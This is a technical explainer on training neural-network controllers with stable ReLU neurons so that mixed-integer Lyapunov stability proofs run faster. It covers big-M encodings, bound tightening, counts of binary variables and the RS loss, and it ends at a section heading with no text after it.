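# Training neural controllers with stable ReLU neurons and sparse weights to speed up mixed-integer stability proofs

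## How does a mixed-integer program prove that a neural controller is stable?

A controller is the part of a machine that reads the machine's current state and issues the next command, such as how much torque to apply or how fast to spin a rotor. Engineers have long derived controllers from equations, and now also train neural networks as controllers. A trained network often performs well in simulation, but simulations cover only the states engineers choose to test, so showing that the machine settles from every state in a region requires a proof. One way to prove this is to write the network, the machine and the claim as a single optimisation problem and give it to a solver.

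The problem is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which has a linear objective, linear constraints, and some variables that must be whole numbers. These variables come from the network's ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron can add a variable that is 0 or 1, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables, so people try to train networks that need fewer of them.

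### The Lyapunov conditions

Take an inverted pendulum, a rod on a motorised pivot that has to balance upright. Its state x consists of an angle and an angular velocity. A discrete-time model gives the state one time step later:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

Here π is the controller, which turns the state into a command, and f is the dynamics, which turn the state and command into the next state. Engineers call this a closed loop because the command depends on the current state and affects the next one. The pendulum's upright, motionless state is an equilibrium, written x*, which means that a pendulum in that state stays there.

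An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay as close as one likes. It is asymptotically stable if they also converge to it. Its region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to it. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) gives these definitions.

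Nobody can follow every trajectory to its end. A Lyapunov function V makes that unnecessary. It assigns a number to each state, rather like an energy, and the proof needs only a statement about one time step. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, require three things on a region around x*:

- V(x*) = 0.
- Positivity: V(x) > 0 at every other state.
- Decrease: V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ −ε₂V(x(t)) at every other state, for a fixed small ε₂ > 0.

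Under the decrease condition, each step multiplies V by at most 1 − ε₂. After t steps, V is at most (1 − ε₂)^t times its starting value, so with ε₂ = 0.01, less than one per cent of that value remains after 500 steps. Since V is zero only at x*, the state must approach x*.

Dai and colleagues define V(x) = φ(x) − φ(x*) + |R(x − x*)|₁, where φ is a ReLU network and R is a matrix with full column rank. The last term is a sum of absolute values, and the rank condition ensures that it is zero only at x*. The term is needed because φ is piecewise linear and x* most likely lies in the interior of one linear piece. If that piece has a nonzero slope, φ(x) − φ(x*) is negative on one side of x*, so without the last term V would not be positive there.

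### From a condition to a maximisation

"For every state in the region" is an awkward thing to check directly, but a solver can look for the state that breaks the condition worst. Let B be the verified region, a bounded set of states around x*, usually a box. For the pendulum Dai and colleagues used all angles from 0 to 360 degrees and angular velocities from −5 to 5 radians per second. They then solve two problems:

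- positivity: maximise ε₁|R(x − x*)|₁ − V(x) over x in B
- decrease: maximise V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) + ε₂V(x(t)) over x(t) in B

The term with ε₁, a constant between 0 and 1, replaces the strict inequality V(x) > 0, which MILP solvers cannot handle. Both expressions equal zero at x*, so neither maximum can be negative. If both maxima are zero, no state in B violates either condition, which proves that the controller is stable. If either maximum is positive, the solver returns a counterexample, the state in B that violates that condition the most. For example, V might increase instead of decrease when the pendulum is at 200 degrees with a velocity of 3.

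In practice, the maximum only has to be zero up to rounding, and Dai and colleagues accept values of the order of 10⁻⁶. All the functions are piecewise affine (flat pieces joined at kinks), so a violation right beside x* grows in proportion to the distance from x* until the next kink. With this tolerance, the check can miss only violations that are very shallow or confined to very small pieces.

The verified box is not necessarily a region of attraction, because a trajectory can start in it, leave, and reach states that were not checked. The proof does establish a region of attraction consisting of the states with V(x) ≤ ρ, provided that this whole sub-level set lies inside the box. V decreases along each trajectory, so a trajectory that starts in the set cannot leave it. Dai and colleagues take ρ to be the smallest value of V on the boundary of the box. In discrete time, a state can jump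 over the boundary without touching it, so this choice is safe only if V also stays above ρ outside the box. Chen and colleagues account for such jumps by requiring every successor of a verified state to stay within the model's domain, and by taking the smallest value of V over all of that domain outside the verified region.

The other limit is that the proof applies only to the model f, which must be piecewise affine for the objective to be piecewise affine. Chen and colleagues assume a piecewise affine plant, while Dai and colleagues fit a small neural network to the pendulum's equations and verify the controller on that network. They tested the true equations only in simulation. The pendulum came upright from every starting state they plotted, including some outside the box, which is encouraging but doesn't prove stability.

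### Encoding one ReLU neuron

The solver still needs linear constraints, and a ReLU has a kink. Let z be the neuron's pre-activation, the weighted sum that arrives at its input, and let y = max(0, z) be its output. Suppose we know numbers l and u, the pre-activation bounds, such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every state in the verified region. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, which deals with image classifiers, encode the neuron with a binary variable a and four inequalities:

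- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

This is the big-M encoding, with l and u as the big-M constants. With l = −2 and u = 3, the last two lines become y ≤ 3a and y ≤ z + 2(1 − a). If a = 0, then y ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0 give y = 0, so y ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the last line becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z, so y ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0. So a indicates which side of the kink the neuron is on, and the four lines reproduce the ReLU exactly.

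Solvers first solve the LP relaxation, a linear program in which a may take any value between 0 and 1 instead of only 0 or 1. For a given z, the output y is largest when its two upper bounds, 3a and z + 2(1 − a), are equal. This happens at a = (z + 2)/5, so y ≤ 3(z + 2)/5. Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, this limits (z, y) to a triangle with corners at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (3, 3). The true neuron's values lie only on the two lower edges. The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where the neuron outputs 0 but the relaxation allows any value up to 1.2.

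In general, the gap at z = 0 is −ul/(u − l). If we knew only that z lies between −20 and 30, the same neuron would have a gap of 12, which is ten times as large. The network would be the same, and the encoding would still be exact once a is 0 or 1, but the relaxation would be looser.

Many controllers, including those of Dai and colleagues, use leaky ReLU neurons, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant c instead of zeroing them. The encoding has the same form and still includes the binary variable, but the gap is multiplied by 1 − c, which reduces it to 1.08 in the example if c = 0.1.

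A neuron needs no binary variable or triangle relaxation when the bounds l and u on its input z fix the sign of z. If l ≥ 0, then y = z everywhere in the region, and Tjeng and colleagues call the neuron stably active. If u ≤ 0, then y = 0 (or cz for a leaky neuron), and they call it stably inactive. All other neurons are unstable. A stable neuron is thus one that acts as a linear function over the verified region. Having only stable neurons is neither necessary nor sufficient for the controller to keep the pendulum upright.

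Whether a neuron counts as stable depends on the region and on how tight the computed bounds are. A neuron that never switches in the region still needs a binary variable if its computed lower bound l is negative and its upper bound u is positive.

### Branch and bound

If the decrease problem has n unstable neurons, the solver first relaxes all n binary variables and solves one linear program. Relaxing can only enlarge the set of options, so the result is an upper bound on the worst violation. If this bound is zero, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the solver picks a binary variable with a fractional value, say a = 0.4, and splits the problem into a copy with a = 0 and a copy with a = 1. Each copy has a tighter relaxation because one triangle has collapsed to an edge. The solver drops a copy if its constraints contradict each other or if its upper bound does not exceed the best value found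 so far. In a stability check, that value is zero from the start because x* achieves it. The solver then splits any remaining copies again.

If the solver can't rule out any cases early, it has to solve 2ⁿ of them, where n is the number of binary variables. Thirty binary variables give about a billion cases, which would take twelve days at a thousand linear programs per second. Forty would take about 35 years. No known algorithm avoids this exponential growth in general. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the RS loss, a training penalty on unstable neurons, cites an earlier proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

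Solvers usually visit far fewer nodes of the tree than the worst case allows, as Dai and colleagues note of their own solver. Tjeng and colleagues counted nodes for eleven combinations of classifier and perturbation size. In nine of them the median was zero, meaning that on at least half the images the solver never had to split on a binary variable. Some images required many more nodes, though, and one network with a median of zero needed 50,360 on its hardest image.

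I would not assume the zero medians hold for controllers. A classifier may be correct by a wide margin, in which case even a loose relaxation gives the right verdict. For a controller, the Lyapunov violation is exactly zero at the equilibrium x*, so there is no margin there, and any slack in the relaxation nearby can push the upper bound above zero and force another split.

Tjeng and colleagues also examined what affects verification time. Two of their classifiers had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLU neurons each, but were trained differently. The one with about 121 unstable neurons per image took 3.5 seconds on average to verify, and the one with about 546 took 136 seconds. A much larger network with 48,064 neurons, of which 312 were unstable, took 46 seconds. The number of unstable neurons predicts time much better than the total number does, but it isn't the only factor. A network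 of only 500 neurons, 298 of them unstable, took 312 seconds. The bounds ruled out none of the wrong labels in advance for that network but nearly seven on average for the large one, a shortcut that has no counterpart in a stability proof.

### Three ways to compute the bounds

Everything so far requires the bounds l and u on each neuron's input. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which finds the bounds one layer at a time. The largest possible input to a neuron is its bias plus the weighted sum of its incoming values, with each value set to its upper bound if its weight is positive and its lower bound if its weight is negative. The smallest possible input uses the opposite bounds. The whole calculation takes a few matrix multiplications.

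Interval arithmetic can overestimate a neuron's range because it assumes that all of the neuron's inputs can reach their extremes at once. For example, if a state x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) can each reach 1, but never at the same time, and their sum is |x|, which is at most 1. If a neuron in the next layer receives that sum minus 1.5, its input ranges from −1.5 to −0.5, so the neuron is stably inactive. Interval arithmetic adds the two maxima and gets a range of −1.5 to 0.5, so the mixed-integer program gives the neuron a binary variable it does not need.

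Linear programming gives tighter bounds by maximising and then minimising the neuron's input subject to the relaxed constraints of all earlier layers. In the example, the two triangles give max(0, x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The right-hand sides add up to 1, so the upper bound on the neuron's input is −0.5 and its binary variable can be removed. This method requires two linear programs per neuron, and *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) warns that this number scales badly for deep and large networks.

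Keeping the earlier binary variables instead of relaxing them turns each of these into a MILP and makes the bounds exact. But this means solving two hard problems per neuron to make one hard problem easier. Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, note that exact bounds are NP-hard to compute. Tjeng and colleagues point out that one can stop such a MILP early and still use the best bound it has reached.

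The differences grow with depth. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) explain in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that interval bounds typically widen exponentially from layer to layer, because the method ignores the dependence between neurons. In the third layer of the digit classifiers of Xiao and colleagues, plain interval arithmetic overcounted the unstable neurons by 128.5 per cent. In the first layer, interval arithmetic is exact if the input set is a box, because the inputs vary independently.

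The best measurements for control come from Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*. They trained 100 controllers, each with six layers of ten neurons, for a linear system with four state variables, and computed how far the closed-loop state could move in a given direction within four time steps. This is a reachability problem rather than a Lyapunov condition, but it chains networks and dynamics in much the same way.

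| Bounding method (Sosnin and Tsay) | Time for the bounds (s) | Time for the main MILP (s) | Solved within an hour, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 | 996 | 76 |
| Linear programs, big-M encoding | 9.4 | 423 | 86 |
| MILPs | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 |

The solving times are averages over the problems that every method finished, which makes the loose bounds look better than they are. Linear programs still have the lowest total time for a single problem. Exact bounds save time only if they are reused, as when solving for many directions with the same controller. The choice of bounds mattered much less for networks with one layer of 60 neurons, where solving took 63 seconds with interval bounds and 44 with linear programs, and every method solved all 100 problems.

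Badilla and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on 96 digit classifiers. Bounds from linear programs were at most about twice as large as exact ones and took much less computation, although exact bounds still worked better on the deepest networks. Sosnin and Tsay found that in a feedback loop, where a good controller shrinks the set of possible states at every step, only the MILP bounds shrank too, while all the bounds that took less computation grew.

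Tjeng and colleagues combine two methods for computing bounds. They run interval arithmetic first, then use linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined, because a tighter bound doesn't change the encoding once the sign is known. Combining the methods cut the time for computing bounds from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds per image and left the search tree the same size.

### The train-and-verify loop

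The first controller and Lyapunov function almost never pass, so the MILP runs inside a training loop. Dai and colleagues use two versions of this loop. In the simpler one, the solver searches for violations and usually finds several counterexamples as it explores the tree. The trainer adds all of them to a training set, then adjusts π and V by gradient descent until no violations remain on that set or it reaches a limit on training passes. The solver then searches again.

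The alternative uses no training set and lowers the worst violation directly, by differentiating the MILP's optimal value with respect to the network weights. The trainer holds the binary variables at their optimal values and keeps only the tight constraints, which leaves a system of linear equations whose solution has an explicit formula. The solver must finish in every round because this method needs the true maximum.

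Chen and colleagues keep the controller fixed and search only for V, using a cutting-plane method that provably ends after finitely many rounds if the set of valid Lyapunov functions is full-dimensional. Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024), in *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, use the same min-max training as Dai and colleagues but construct V so that positivity holds automatically, which leaves only the decrease problem to solve. They report half the training time.

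The MILPs therefore have to be solved again in every round. For the pendulum, Dai and colleagues began with a small box, 36 degrees to either side of upright and velocities up to 1, where both versions converged within a few minutes. They then enlarged the box in stages, starting each stage from the previous networks, and the full box took up to three hours. They name the MILPs as the speed bottleneck. Every weight update also invalidates the old bounds l and u, so bounds that took twenty minutes to compute can be used for only one round. A round can be short if the candidate is bad and any counterexample is enough for training, because the solver can then stop at the first violation it finds. In the last round there is no counterexample left to find, so the solver has to close every branch of the tree.

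## Which parts of the closed loop supply the binary variables?

The number of branches the solver may have to close depends on the number of binary variables. In the decrease condition of Dai and colleagues, most of these variables come from outside the controller.

Checking the condition at a state x starts with the controller network, which turns x into a raw command. A clamp then restricts that command to the motors' limits, and a dynamics network computes the next state from x and the clamped command. The Lyapunov function is evaluated at both x and the next state. The MILP has to encode all of these steps, so it contains two copies of the Lyapunov network. The copies share their weights but have separate binary variables, because a neuron can be on different sides of its kink at x and at the next state.

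Two steps outside the networks also need binary variables. In the term |R(x − x*)|₁, the absolute value of each entry has a kink at zero, so every entry needs a variable for its sign, at both states. The clamp has two kinks, one at each limit. Dai and colleagues write it with two ReLUs:

clamp(α) = up − ReLU(up − lo − ReLU(α − lo))

With limits of −1 and 1 and a raw command of 3, the inner ReLU gives 4, the outer one gives 0, and the result is 1. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) uses the same formula.

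Dai and colleagues publish the hidden-layer sizes for the pendulum, a quadrotor (a small helicopter with four rotors) and a simplified quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. The sums below are calculated from those sizes, and Dai and colleagues do not report them.

| Source of binary variables | Pendulum | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics network | 5 + 5 = 10 | 7 + 7 = 14 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
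| Controller network | 2 + 2 = 4 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 16 + 8 = 24 |
| Lyapunov network at the present state | 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 | 10 + 10 + 4 = 24 | 16 + 12 + 8 = 36 |
| Lyapunov network at the next state | 16 | 24 | 36 |
| 1-norm at both states | 2 + 2 = 4 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| Clamp | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | **52** | **88** | **148** |

The 1-norm row assumes that R is square, as its parameterization suggests. The clamp row assumes the usual inputs for these machines: one torque, two rotor thrusts and four rotor thrusts, respectively. The totals are upper limits because a neuron needs no binary variable if its bounds fix its sign. Dai and colleagues do not report how many neurons this excludes.

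The positivity condition is a much smaller problem. It involves only the present state, so it contains one copy of the Lyapunov network and neither of the other two networks.

### How much the controller contributes

The controller network supplies 8 per cent of the binary variables for the pendulum, 11 per cent for the 2D quadrotor and 16 per cent for the 3D quadrotor. The two copies of the Lyapunov network supply 62, 55 and 49 per cent, respectively. If a regularizer made every controller neuron stable, the controller would be linear apart from its clamp, but the total number of binary variables would fall only from 52 to 48 for the pendulum, from 88 to 78 for the 2D quadrotor and from 148 to 124 for the 3D quadrotor.

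Even so, removing four binary variables cuts the worst-case number of cases by a factor of 16, and removing 24 cuts it by a factor of about 17 million. But 2¹²⁴ cases would remain for the 3D quadrotor. A regularizer for this formulation has to act on the Lyapunov network as well, where each neuron that is stable at both states removes two binary variables.

### Binary variables that the objective makes redundant

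Some of the 52, 88 or 148 binary variables are unnecessary regardless of the bounds. The decrease problem maximises V(x(t+1)) − (1 − ε₂)V(x(t)), which favours a large V at the next state and a small V at the present one. In the present-state norm, a variable s encodes each absolute value |r|. The constraints s ≥ r and s ≥ −r keep s at or above |r|, and the maximisation pushes it down to exactly |r|. The binary variable only stops s from exceeding |r|, which the objective already does. The present-state norm therefore needs no binary variables, which reduces the three totals by 2, 6 and 12 respectively.

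The same reasoning applies to the last hidden layer of the Lyapunov network. Each neuron in that layer enters the objective through a single output weight, with opposite signs at the next and present states. The objective pushes the neuron's output down in one of these two copies, where the lower constraints alone give the right value. One of the neuron's two binary variables is therefore redundant. Removing these variables cuts the totals by another 4, 4 and 8, to 46, 78 and 128. The encoding in Dai and colleagues includes the redundant variables, which do not harm the relaxation, but the solver never has to branch on them to complete the proof.

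Making the Lyapunov network convex extends the saving to a whole copy of the network. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, test input-convex networks, in which the weights between hidden layers cannot be negative. Raising the output of any hidden neuron can then only raise V. The objective pushes V down at the present state, which also pushes every hidden neuron down to its correct value, so linear constraints suffice. If the Lyapunov networks of Dai and colleagues had this form and the same sizes, the present-state copy would need none of its 16, 24 or 36 binary variables. The next-state copy would still need its own, because the objective pushes V up there. The encoding Ledesma Martin and Pauli describe doesn't use this shortcut and gives a binary variable to every neuron whose bounds straddle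 zero. A drawback of convex functions is that their sub-level sets are convex, so they can't trace a region of attraction that bends inwards.

### Why the two copies need separate bounds

The first copy's pre-activation bounds must hold for every state in the verified region, while the second copy's must hold for a different set, the states that the system can reach from that region in one step.

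In an example system, the position p and velocity v both lie between −1 and 1 in the verified region. After one step, the velocity can carry the position anywhere between −1.1 and 1.1, while the controller brakes the velocity to between −0.7 and 0.7. A Lyapunov neuron with input p + 1.05 is stably active at the present state, where its input is at least 0.05, but unstable at the next, where its input can be as low as −0.05. A neuron with input v − 0.8 is unstable at the present state, where its input can reach 0.2, but stably inactive at the next, where its input is at most −0.1.

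Reusing the first copy's bounds for the second would make the proof invalid. The MILP would either treat the neuron with input p + 1.05 as linear, giving it an output of −0.05 at a next state where the true output is 0, or exclude that next state, in which case the solver could miss a violation there. Bounds wide enough for both sets would be safe, but they would leave both neurons unstable in both copies.

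The second copy of the Lyapunov network is also harder to bound because more layers precede it. In all three systems of Dai and colleagues, the network's last hidden layer is the third ReLU layer after the present state in the first copy. In the second copy it is the ninth, after two layers each in the controller, the clamp, the dynamics network and the Lyapunov network itself. Interval bounds tend to widen with each layer, so a neuron in the second copy may get a binary variable even if it never switches at the next state. The clamp limits this somewhat, because it keeps the command entering the dynamics network within the motor limits however loose the bounds on the controller are.

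A controller with tight bounds could help indirectly by narrowing the computed range of next states, which would fix more neurons in the dynamics network and the second Lyapunov copy. The benefit depends on how strongly the command affects the next state, and that effect may be small for a short time step.

### Changing the Lyapunov function

A quadratic Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a positive definite matrix, has no kinks and so needs no binary variables at either state. Chen and colleagues use one with two controllers. The first has three layers of ten neurons and drives a linear system, so the controller supplies 30 binary variables before bounds eliminate any, and the plant supplies none. The second has two layers of 20 neurons and balances a pendulum next to an elastic wall. The controller supplies 40 binary variables and the plant adds two, one for free motion and one for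 contact with the wall. Both problems also need a few binary variables to exclude a small box around the equilibrium, since a point outside the box must lie beyond at least one of its faces. In this formulation the controller supplies nearly all the binary variables, so it makes sense to regularize only the controller.

The objective is now the difference of two quadratic functions, which curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so the problem becomes a nonconvex mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP). Fixing all the binary variables in a MILP leaves a linear program, but here it can leave a nonconvex quadratic problem, so the solver may also have to split the ranges of continuous variables (spatial branching). Schwan and colleagues describe MIQPs as generically harder than MILPs.

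A quadratic function is also less flexible. Chen and colleagues scaled up a reference region until the search for V failed, and the quadratic functions reached 0.89 of full size for the linear system and 0.81 for the pendulum. A piecewise quadratic function, which takes both the present and the next state as inputs, reached full size for both systems. But its decrease condition involves the state two steps ahead, so the controller and the plant appear twice, each time with their own bounds, and the numbers of binary variables double to 60 and 84. Total solver time rose from 9.8 to 51.4 seconds for the linear system and from 9.9 to 124.2 seconds for the pendulum, although the search needed fewer rounds. The extra binary variables don't explain all of the increase, because the regions were also larger and the quadratic form had more terms.

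A quadratic Lyapunov function reduces the number of binary variables only if it contains no network. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also test V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a ReLU network built so that V is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. This removes the positivity problem, but the decrease problem still contains two copies of G and is also an MIQP. For their convex networks, the extra term that keeps V positive can be either a squared norm or a 1-norm. The 1-norm adds kinks but keeps the problem an MILP.

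### Changing the dynamics or the limits

Engineers who know the equations of motion don't need the dynamics network, which supplies 10, 14 and 20 of the binary variables in the table. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) verify systems whose equations need only be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the next state changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state and command. A MILP can't contain a sine or a product of two variables, so they replace f with piecewise-linear bounds. Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the region into boxes and compute one affine lower bound and one affine upper bound on f for each box, a pair that needs no binary variables.

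The next state in the MILP can then lie anywhere between the two bounds, including at states the real system never reaches. A negative maximum still proves that V decreases throughout the cell, and the proof now covers the actual equations instead of a network fitted to them. A positive maximum is inconclusive, because the violation may exist only in the gap between the bounds. Smaller cells narrow the gap and fix the sign of more neurons, but each cell requires a separate MILP. The total time falls only if the MILPs become easy enough to offset the increase in their number.

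Limits on the command can also add binary variables. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues replace the network's output with the nearest command that satisfies the motor limits and keeps the next state inside the region. Finding that command is a small optimisation problem whose optimality conditions need one binary variable per inequality constraint, whereas a clamp needs two per input.

### Why equal counts can take different times

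With 52 binary variables, a solver may have to check up to about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ cases. Dai and colleagues verified the pendulum controller within hours, so bounds and pruning must have removed almost all of them. The number of cases the solver can discard depends on the relaxation as well as the number of binary variables.

Two neurons with one binary variable each can have very different big-M constants. Schwan et al. and Chen et al. both note that tighter bounds let the solver prune branches more efficiently, so some regularizers penalize these constants. The effect of a loose bound also depends on the weights that follow the neuron, because a loose neuron with a tiny outgoing weight hardly changes the bound on the violation.

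Two encodings with the same constants can differ in tightness. Take a ReLU neuron y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) whose inputs both lie between −1 and 1, so that l = −2 and u = 2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 the true output is 0, but the big-M relaxation allows any value up to 1. The inequality y ≤ x₂ + 1 holds for every possible input, and at this point it forces y to be 0. Adding it tightens the relaxation without changing the constants or the number of binary variables. Schwan and colleagues point out that the big-M relaxation is looser than the convex hull, the tightest convex description of the network's inputs and outputs, and that inequalities of this kind, called cuts, can close some of the gap.

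The arrangement of the neurons also affects solve time. With interval bounds, Sosnin and Tsay's mixed-integer problems took far longer to solve for six-layer controllers than for single-layer ones with the same total of 60 neurons, although looser bounds in the deeper networks may also have left more neurons unstable.

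## How can training keep neurons always on or always off?

A neuron needs no binary variable if its bounds l and u have the same sign. Both bounds depend on the network's weights, so a trainer can influence them by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = task loss + w × (sum of the penalties for all neurons)

The penalty is high when a neuron's bounds straddle zero. The penalty's weight w sets how much task performance training gives up to keep neurons always on or always off.

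### The RS loss

Xiao and colleagues start from the product sign(u)·sign(l), which is 1 for a stable neuron and −1 for an unstable one. The ideal penalty would be the negative of this product, but gradient descent can't use it. A small change in the weights almost never flips a sign, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The RS loss replaces it with a smooth function:

F(u, l) = −tanh(1 + u·l)

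Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. F is close to −1 when both bounds are far on the same side of zero, and close to 1 when they are far apart on opposite sides. If one bound is exactly zero, F is −0.76.

The slopes of F with respect to the two bounds are

∂F/∂u = −l·s and ∂F/∂l = −u·s, where s = 1 − tanh²(1 + u·l).

For an unstable neuron, l is negative and u is positive, so the slope for u is positive and the slope for l is negative. Gradient descent moves each bound against its slope, so it lowers u and raises l, which narrows the interval. With l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, s is 0.60 and both slopes have size 0.30. With l = −2 and u = 0.2, the slope is 1.42 for u but only −0.14 for l, so training mostly moves the bound that is already close to zero. Once the neuron is stable, gradient descent moves both bounds further from zero, which leaves a margin for later weight updates.

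The trainer can't set l and u directly, so it passes these slopes back through the bound calculation to the weights and biases. Changing a neuron's bias shifts its interval, and shrinking its incoming weights narrows the interval.

### Computing bounds during training

Solving linear programs after every update would take too long, so Xiao and colleagues use interval arithmetic, which gradients can pass through. The penalty then applies to every unstable neuron, but also to some neurons that never switch, which restricts the network for no benefit.

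An improved version of interval arithmetic reduces this error. Suppose an input z between 0 and 1 feeds two neurons whose pre-activations are z + 2 and −z + 2, and a neuron in the next layer adds their outputs. Plain interval arithmetic gives the two outputs ranges of 2 to 3 and 1 to 2, so it gives the sum a range of 3 to 5. But both neurons are always active, so their outputs equal their pre-activations and the sum is (z + 2) + (−z + 2) = 4. The improved version makes this substitution for every neuron known to be always active, which lets terms from earlier layers cancel.

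The improved version can't do this for unstable neurons. In the earlier example with max(0, x) and max(0, −x), both neurons are unstable, so it gives the same loose range as the plain version. Its bounds therefore tend to tighten as the RS loss makes more neurons always active.

The substitution multiplies whole weight matrices together, and the number of multiplications grows with the square of the network's depth. It also takes so much memory that Xiao and colleagues cut the batch size from 128 examples to 16. The benefit of improved bounds varied. On one set of digit classifiers, training with improved bounds instead of plain ones reduced the unstable neurons per image from 217 to 108 and the average solving time from 8.50 seconds to 1.13. Plain bounds were hardly better than training without the RS loss, which gave a solving time of 9.41 seconds. On one set of photo classifiers, proofs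 were faster with plain bounds than with improved ones (6.30 seconds against 13.50), but test accuracy was 3.3 percentage points lower.

### The original results on image classifiers

Xiao and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). For each test image, a MILP solver had 120 seconds to prove that no change of up to ε in each pixel could alter a correct label. Provable accuracy is the share of images with such a proof. Networks trained with and without the RS loss all had L1 regularization, weight pruning and ReLU pruning, so the table shows what the RS loss added.

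| Images and ε | Average solving time (s) | Unstable neurons | Test accuracy (%) | Provable accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 6.43 → 0.49 | 278 → 101 | 98.94 → 98.68 | 91.58 → 94.33 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 9.41 → 1.13 | 198 → 108 | 98.40 → 98.10 | 86.45 → 89.79 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 11.80 → 2.78 | 161 → 102 | 97.75 → 97.33 | 77.99 → 80.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 21.75 → 13.50 | 360 → 234 | 64.64 → 61.12 | 45.53 → 45.93 |
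| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 82.91 → 22.33 | 666 → 54 | 50.69 → 40.45 | 7.09 → 20.27 |

On MNIST the solver was 4 to 13 times faster, and test accuracy fell by less than 0.5 points. At ε = 0.1, a network trained with about four times the penalty weight had 16 per cent as many unstable neurons as the one trained without the RS loss. The solver took one sixty-fifth of the time, and accuracy fell by 1.00 point. On CIFAR-10 the solver was 1.6 to 3.7 times faster, and accuracy fell by much more.

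In the last row, provable accuracy nearly tripled with the RS loss, mainly because the solver finished more often, leaving 2.5 per cent of images undecided instead of 26 per cent. But accuracy against a strong simulated attack fell from 31.28 to 26.78 per cent, so the network that was easier to verify may well have been less robust.

The solving times also exclude the time to compute bounds and build the MILP. For a larger MNIST network trained with the RS loss, solving took 0.27 seconds per image and building took 157 seconds. In a train-and-verify loop for a controller, both steps repeat in every round.

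The accuracy losses for classifiers don't predict those for controllers, because the verified region is different. A classifier is verified over a small box around one image, so the same neuron can be always on near a picture of a 3 and always off near a picture of a 7. It is stable in both boxes and still helps to tell the images apart. A controller is verified over one box containing all its states, and a neuron that is stable over that box adds no kink to the control law there. Some neurons must therefore switch within the box for the controller to be nonlinear.

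### Why the RS loss can fail on large state boxes

A large box also tends to give wide intervals, and the RS loss has almost no gradient when one bound is far below zero and the other far above it. The following slopes come from the formula for F, for intervals centred on zero.

| Interval | Size of each slope |
|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.30 |
| −1 to 1 | 1.00 |
| −2 to 2 | 0.020 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.0000014 |
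| −5 to 5 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |

For the widest interval, the penalty is almost at its maximum, but its slope is too small to help training lower it. In practice the slope is exactly zero, because software usually computes s as 1 − tanh², and tanh rounds to −1 here.

Such intervals arise easily in control. The pendulum box of Dai and colleagues extends about 3.14 radians and 5 radians per second to either side of its centre, so a first-layer neuron with a weight of 1 on each state variable has an interval that extends 8.14 to either side of its midpoint. If the midpoint is zero, the slope is about 10⁻⁵⁵. Rescaling both state variables to between −1 and 1 would narrow the interval to −2 to 2, where the slope is still only 0.020.

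The RS loss still works on a wide interval if one end is close to zero. For example, with l = −0.1 and u = 10, the product u·l is only −1, and the loss's slope with respect to l has size 10.

One remedy is to divide both bounds by a constant before applying the formula. Dividing by 5 turns the interval from −5 to 5 into −1 to 1, and the slope with respect to the original bounds becomes 0.2. The trainer has to hold this constant fixed when computing gradients, because if the constant shrank with the interval, narrowing an interval centred on zero would not lower the penalty.

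Another remedy is to start training with a small box and enlarge it. Xiao and colleagues did something similar for a different reason. They raised the strength of the simulated attack from 0.01 to ε over the first half of training to help it converge. With a box one tenth of the final size, a first-layer interval of −5 to 5 becomes −0.5 to 0.5, where the RS loss has a useful slope. But a neuron that is stable on the small box may become unstable when the box grows. If training shifts its interval to 0.1 to 1.1, enlarging the box tenfold in one step makes it −4.4 to 5.6, and the slope vanishes again. If the box grows in small steps, the lower bound falls only slightly below zero each time, and the RS loss can push it back. The staged training of Dai and colleagues would suit this approach, although their steps might be too large.

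### Penalties that do not saturate

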